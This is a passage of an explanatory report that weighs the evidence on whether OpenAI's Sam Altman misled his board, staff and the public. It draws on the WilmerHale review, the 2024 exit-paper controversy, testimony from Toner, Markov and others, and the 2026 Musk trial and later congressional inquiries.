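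In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but, as OODAloop (2024) noted, not the report itself. According to the summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that:

- the November announcement accurately gave the old board's reasons
- the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, and not concern about product safety, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners
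- the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns
- his conduct "did not mandate removal"

Either side could find support in WilmerHale's review. It confirmed that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but the summary doesn't include a finding on whether he had misled them. The new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN*, 2024).

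### What the exit papers added

Until May 2024, outsiders had little evidence about Altman's candor except the word of the people involved. The board's complaint was about private conversations, and the investigators' report was secret. Once the exit papers became public, anyone could compare Altman's post with a contract he had signed. Readers could disagree about what the signature proved, but they didn't have to rely on a former director's memory of what he had said.

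The denial came six months after the board fired Altman, so it cannot have been a reason for the firing. The exit terms could have been one, because Altman signed the company agreement in April 2023, but the old board does not seem to have cited them. They do not appear in its announcement or in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, and the directors did not mention them in the interviews and testimony reported since.

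The episode is only indirect evidence about whether Altman misled his board before it fired him in 2023. If he lied to the public and his staff in May 2024, it is somewhat more likely that he had also misled the board. But that inference requires proof that he lied, and the signature alone is not enough. A reader who distrusts Altman because of the firing may also count the same suspicion twice, by taking the denial for a lie and then treating the lie as proof that the board was right.

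The exit papers also came out in a bad month for OpenAI. Jan Leike had just accused the company of neglecting safety. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that a ChatGPT voice resembled hers after she refused to provide one, but OpenAI disputed her complaint. Fortune (2024) wrote that the company "suddenly appears to be on the brink of a civil war". These other controversies make it hard to say how much of the damage to Altman's reputation came from the equity threats.

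### Did the terms keep people quiet during the crisis?

Piper's explanation for former employees' silence concerned the resignations of May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, extended it to staff who had doubts about the company.

The argument also applies to November 2023, when the board fired Altman. Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI more than six months earlier, so his non-disparagement agreement already bound him, as it did others who had signed. Current employees could campaign for Altman freely. The public therefore heard much more from people who had stayed than from those who had left, some of them presumably because they were unhappy.

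The non-disparagement terms in the exit papers probably distorted the debate, but it is unclear by how much. Many former employees would have known nothing about Altman's dealings with the board, and some may have had no complaint. The directors knew the most, and no evidence has emerged that the terms bound them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised the possibility that former directors had signed something similar, but only as an assumption. It also counted only seven people who had publicly said they were free of the terms.

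The non-disparagement clause may also have discouraged some former employees from criticising Altman to WilmerHale's investigators. It made exceptions for courts and government agencies, which would not cover a private law firm, although lawyers working for OpenAI's board are arguably not a "third party" under the clause. OpenAI did not say in its summary of the review whether WilmerHale spoke to any former employees bound by the clause.

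### Toner's account

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing to *The TED AI Show*, which released it on 28 May 2024, six days after Vox published the documents. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board".

Toner gave two main examples, Hetzner reports. The first was that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". The second involved a paper she co-published in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. She said Altman lied to other directors to get her removed from the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

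Toner also said the board took so long to act because Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. Critics can easily fit his denial into this account, since not knowing about a contract term is an innocuous explanation, but an executive who really hadn't known would say the same thing.

She did not list the exit terms among her reasons, but the interview may well have taken place before Vox's first article on 17 May, while the terms were still secret. She said on X that she had recorded it "a few weeks ago".

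Toner had lost her board seat in the affair, so she had a reason to justify herself. Some of her examples are also easier to check than others. Other directors could confirm or deny her claim that Altman didn't tell the board about the ChatGPT launch in advance, but the story about her paper depends on what he said to individual colleagues.

### Todor Markov's declaration

The most direct accusation that Altman lied about the exit papers came from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An amicus brief presents arguments to the judge from people who are not parties to the case. Markov attached a three-page sworn declaration.

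In Markov's account, as reported by Futurism, he learned of the exit terms in 2024. At an all-hands meeting about the terms, Altman told staff that he had not known about them. Vox then published the documents with Altman's signature.

Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity". He concluded that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the lifetime non-disparagement agreements and about his own part in making people sign them. He inferred that Altman was very likely lying to staff about other important matters too, including whether OpenAI meant to keep to its charter, in which it promised to develop artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit. He believed the charter had been a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic employees, and OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company strengthened that belief.

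Markov's declaration has three parts, and they deserve different amounts of trust:

- **What Altman said at the meeting.** Markov can speak to this from his own experience, and he did so under oath. It adds something to the post on X, because it means that Altman gave a similar denial to his own employees. The published accounts do not give Altman's exact words, though, and they matter a great deal here.
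- **That the denial was a lie.** Markov inferred this from the documents that everyone else had seen. If Altman told staff he knew nothing about any threat to equity, his signature counts against him. If he spoke only about the non-disparagement agreements, it doesn't contradict him.
- **That he was lying about the charter as well.** This depends on the previous step and then goes much further. People can lie about an embarrassing contract and be sincere about their company's purpose.

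Markov had moved to Anthropic, which is some reason to treat what he said about Altman with caution. But he told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because he still held OpenAI equity. OpenAI did not comment directly on his statements about Altman. It replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that its mission would stay the same, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

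Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to resolve. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claims would hold up, so more evidence is of little use. She did not decide whether Markov's account was true.

Two months later, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of concerns about the company and its leaders drawn from legal complaints, media reports, social media posts and open letters. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that much of the material was already public. Her article covers Altman's firing and former colleagues' criticisms of him but does not mention the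 exit papers. Such a compilation can make a pattern easier to see, but repeating the Vox documents would not make them stronger evidence of what Altman knew.

### Altman's honesty at the Musk trial

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026, and Musk's lawyers spent much of it on Altman's character.

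Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave some of the most specific testimony. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also said that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her. She complained that he would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

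The former directors said they had lost trust in Altman over time. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien add that Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

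Sutskever's memo is useful because he wrote it before the firing, so he cannot have shaped it to fit the later argument over the exit papers or Musk's lawsuit. The other witnesses gave their accounts afterward, and some had their own interests. Murati now runs another AI company, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Bret Taylor, who chairs the current board, defended Altman, telling the jury that "Sam has done a great job as CEO", according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*.

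When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened the cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He agreed that people had called him a liar but rejected the description.

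Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that Altman blamed his firing on "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also doubted that a lack of candor was the board's full reason. WilmerHale found that the November announcement accurately stated the board's reasons, which makes his doubt harder to sustain.

Molo then raised Altman's 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Altman had said that he had no equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no *direct* stake. His statement to the Senate can be defended on that basis, but a senator asking about his financial interests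 would surely have wanted to know about an indirect stake.

Both this argument and the one over the exit papers depend on how narrowly one reads Altman's words. The Senate statement is in one respect harder to excuse, because an executive can plausibly miss a clause on page 51 of a contract but is less likely not to know that an organisation he used to run had invested in his own company. How misleading the omission was depends partly on the size of the stake, which the trial coverage does not give.

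Altman's lawyers complained in a filing about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. During the questioning the judge reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

**The published accounts of the trial do not mention the exit papers.** The reports of Altman's cross-examination by the Associated Press, Bloomberg, CNN, Daily Journal and The Mendocino Voice (2026) cover his firing, his investments and his Senate testimony, but not his denial or the company agreement. The exit papers are also absent from the reported testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who appears to be the Rosemary Campbell named in the 2025 brief. Molo may have mentioned them, since he went through a long list of people whom Altman had allegedly misled and reporters did not print all of it. But there is no report that Altman answered a question under oath about what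 he knew in April 2023.

The gap is surprising, given how much time Molo spent on honesty. One possible reason is that the episode had little to do with Musk's claim, which concerned promises about a charity. Another is that Molo may have lacked the internal records to challenge a plea of ignorance.

### The verdict and later inquiries

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A claim brought after the legal deadline fails even if everything in it is true, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman was honest with Musk, the board or anyone else. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

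Musk was not a neutral critic. OpenAI argued throughout that he was trying to harm a competitor, and in 2025 he had made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of the company. His motives are a good reason to be wary of how his lawyers selected and framed the evidence, but they matter less for the sworn answers of people like McCauley, who had formed her view of Altman before Musk sued.

Official inquiries have since focused on Altman's finances. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to him about possible conflicts of interest and asked for OpenAI's policies on them since 2015. The letter cites press reports that the old board had worried about how little it knew of his investments. It also raises his reported proposal that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million.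 It does not mention the exit papers. On 12 May the attorneys general of ten states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize OpenAI's filings when it goes public, according to Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

Twenty House Democrats came closer to the original subject in a letter dated 29 October 2026. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that month, they asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. They also complained about an earlier reply from the company, which had left out that two employees had warned executives, months before a security breach, that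 OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.
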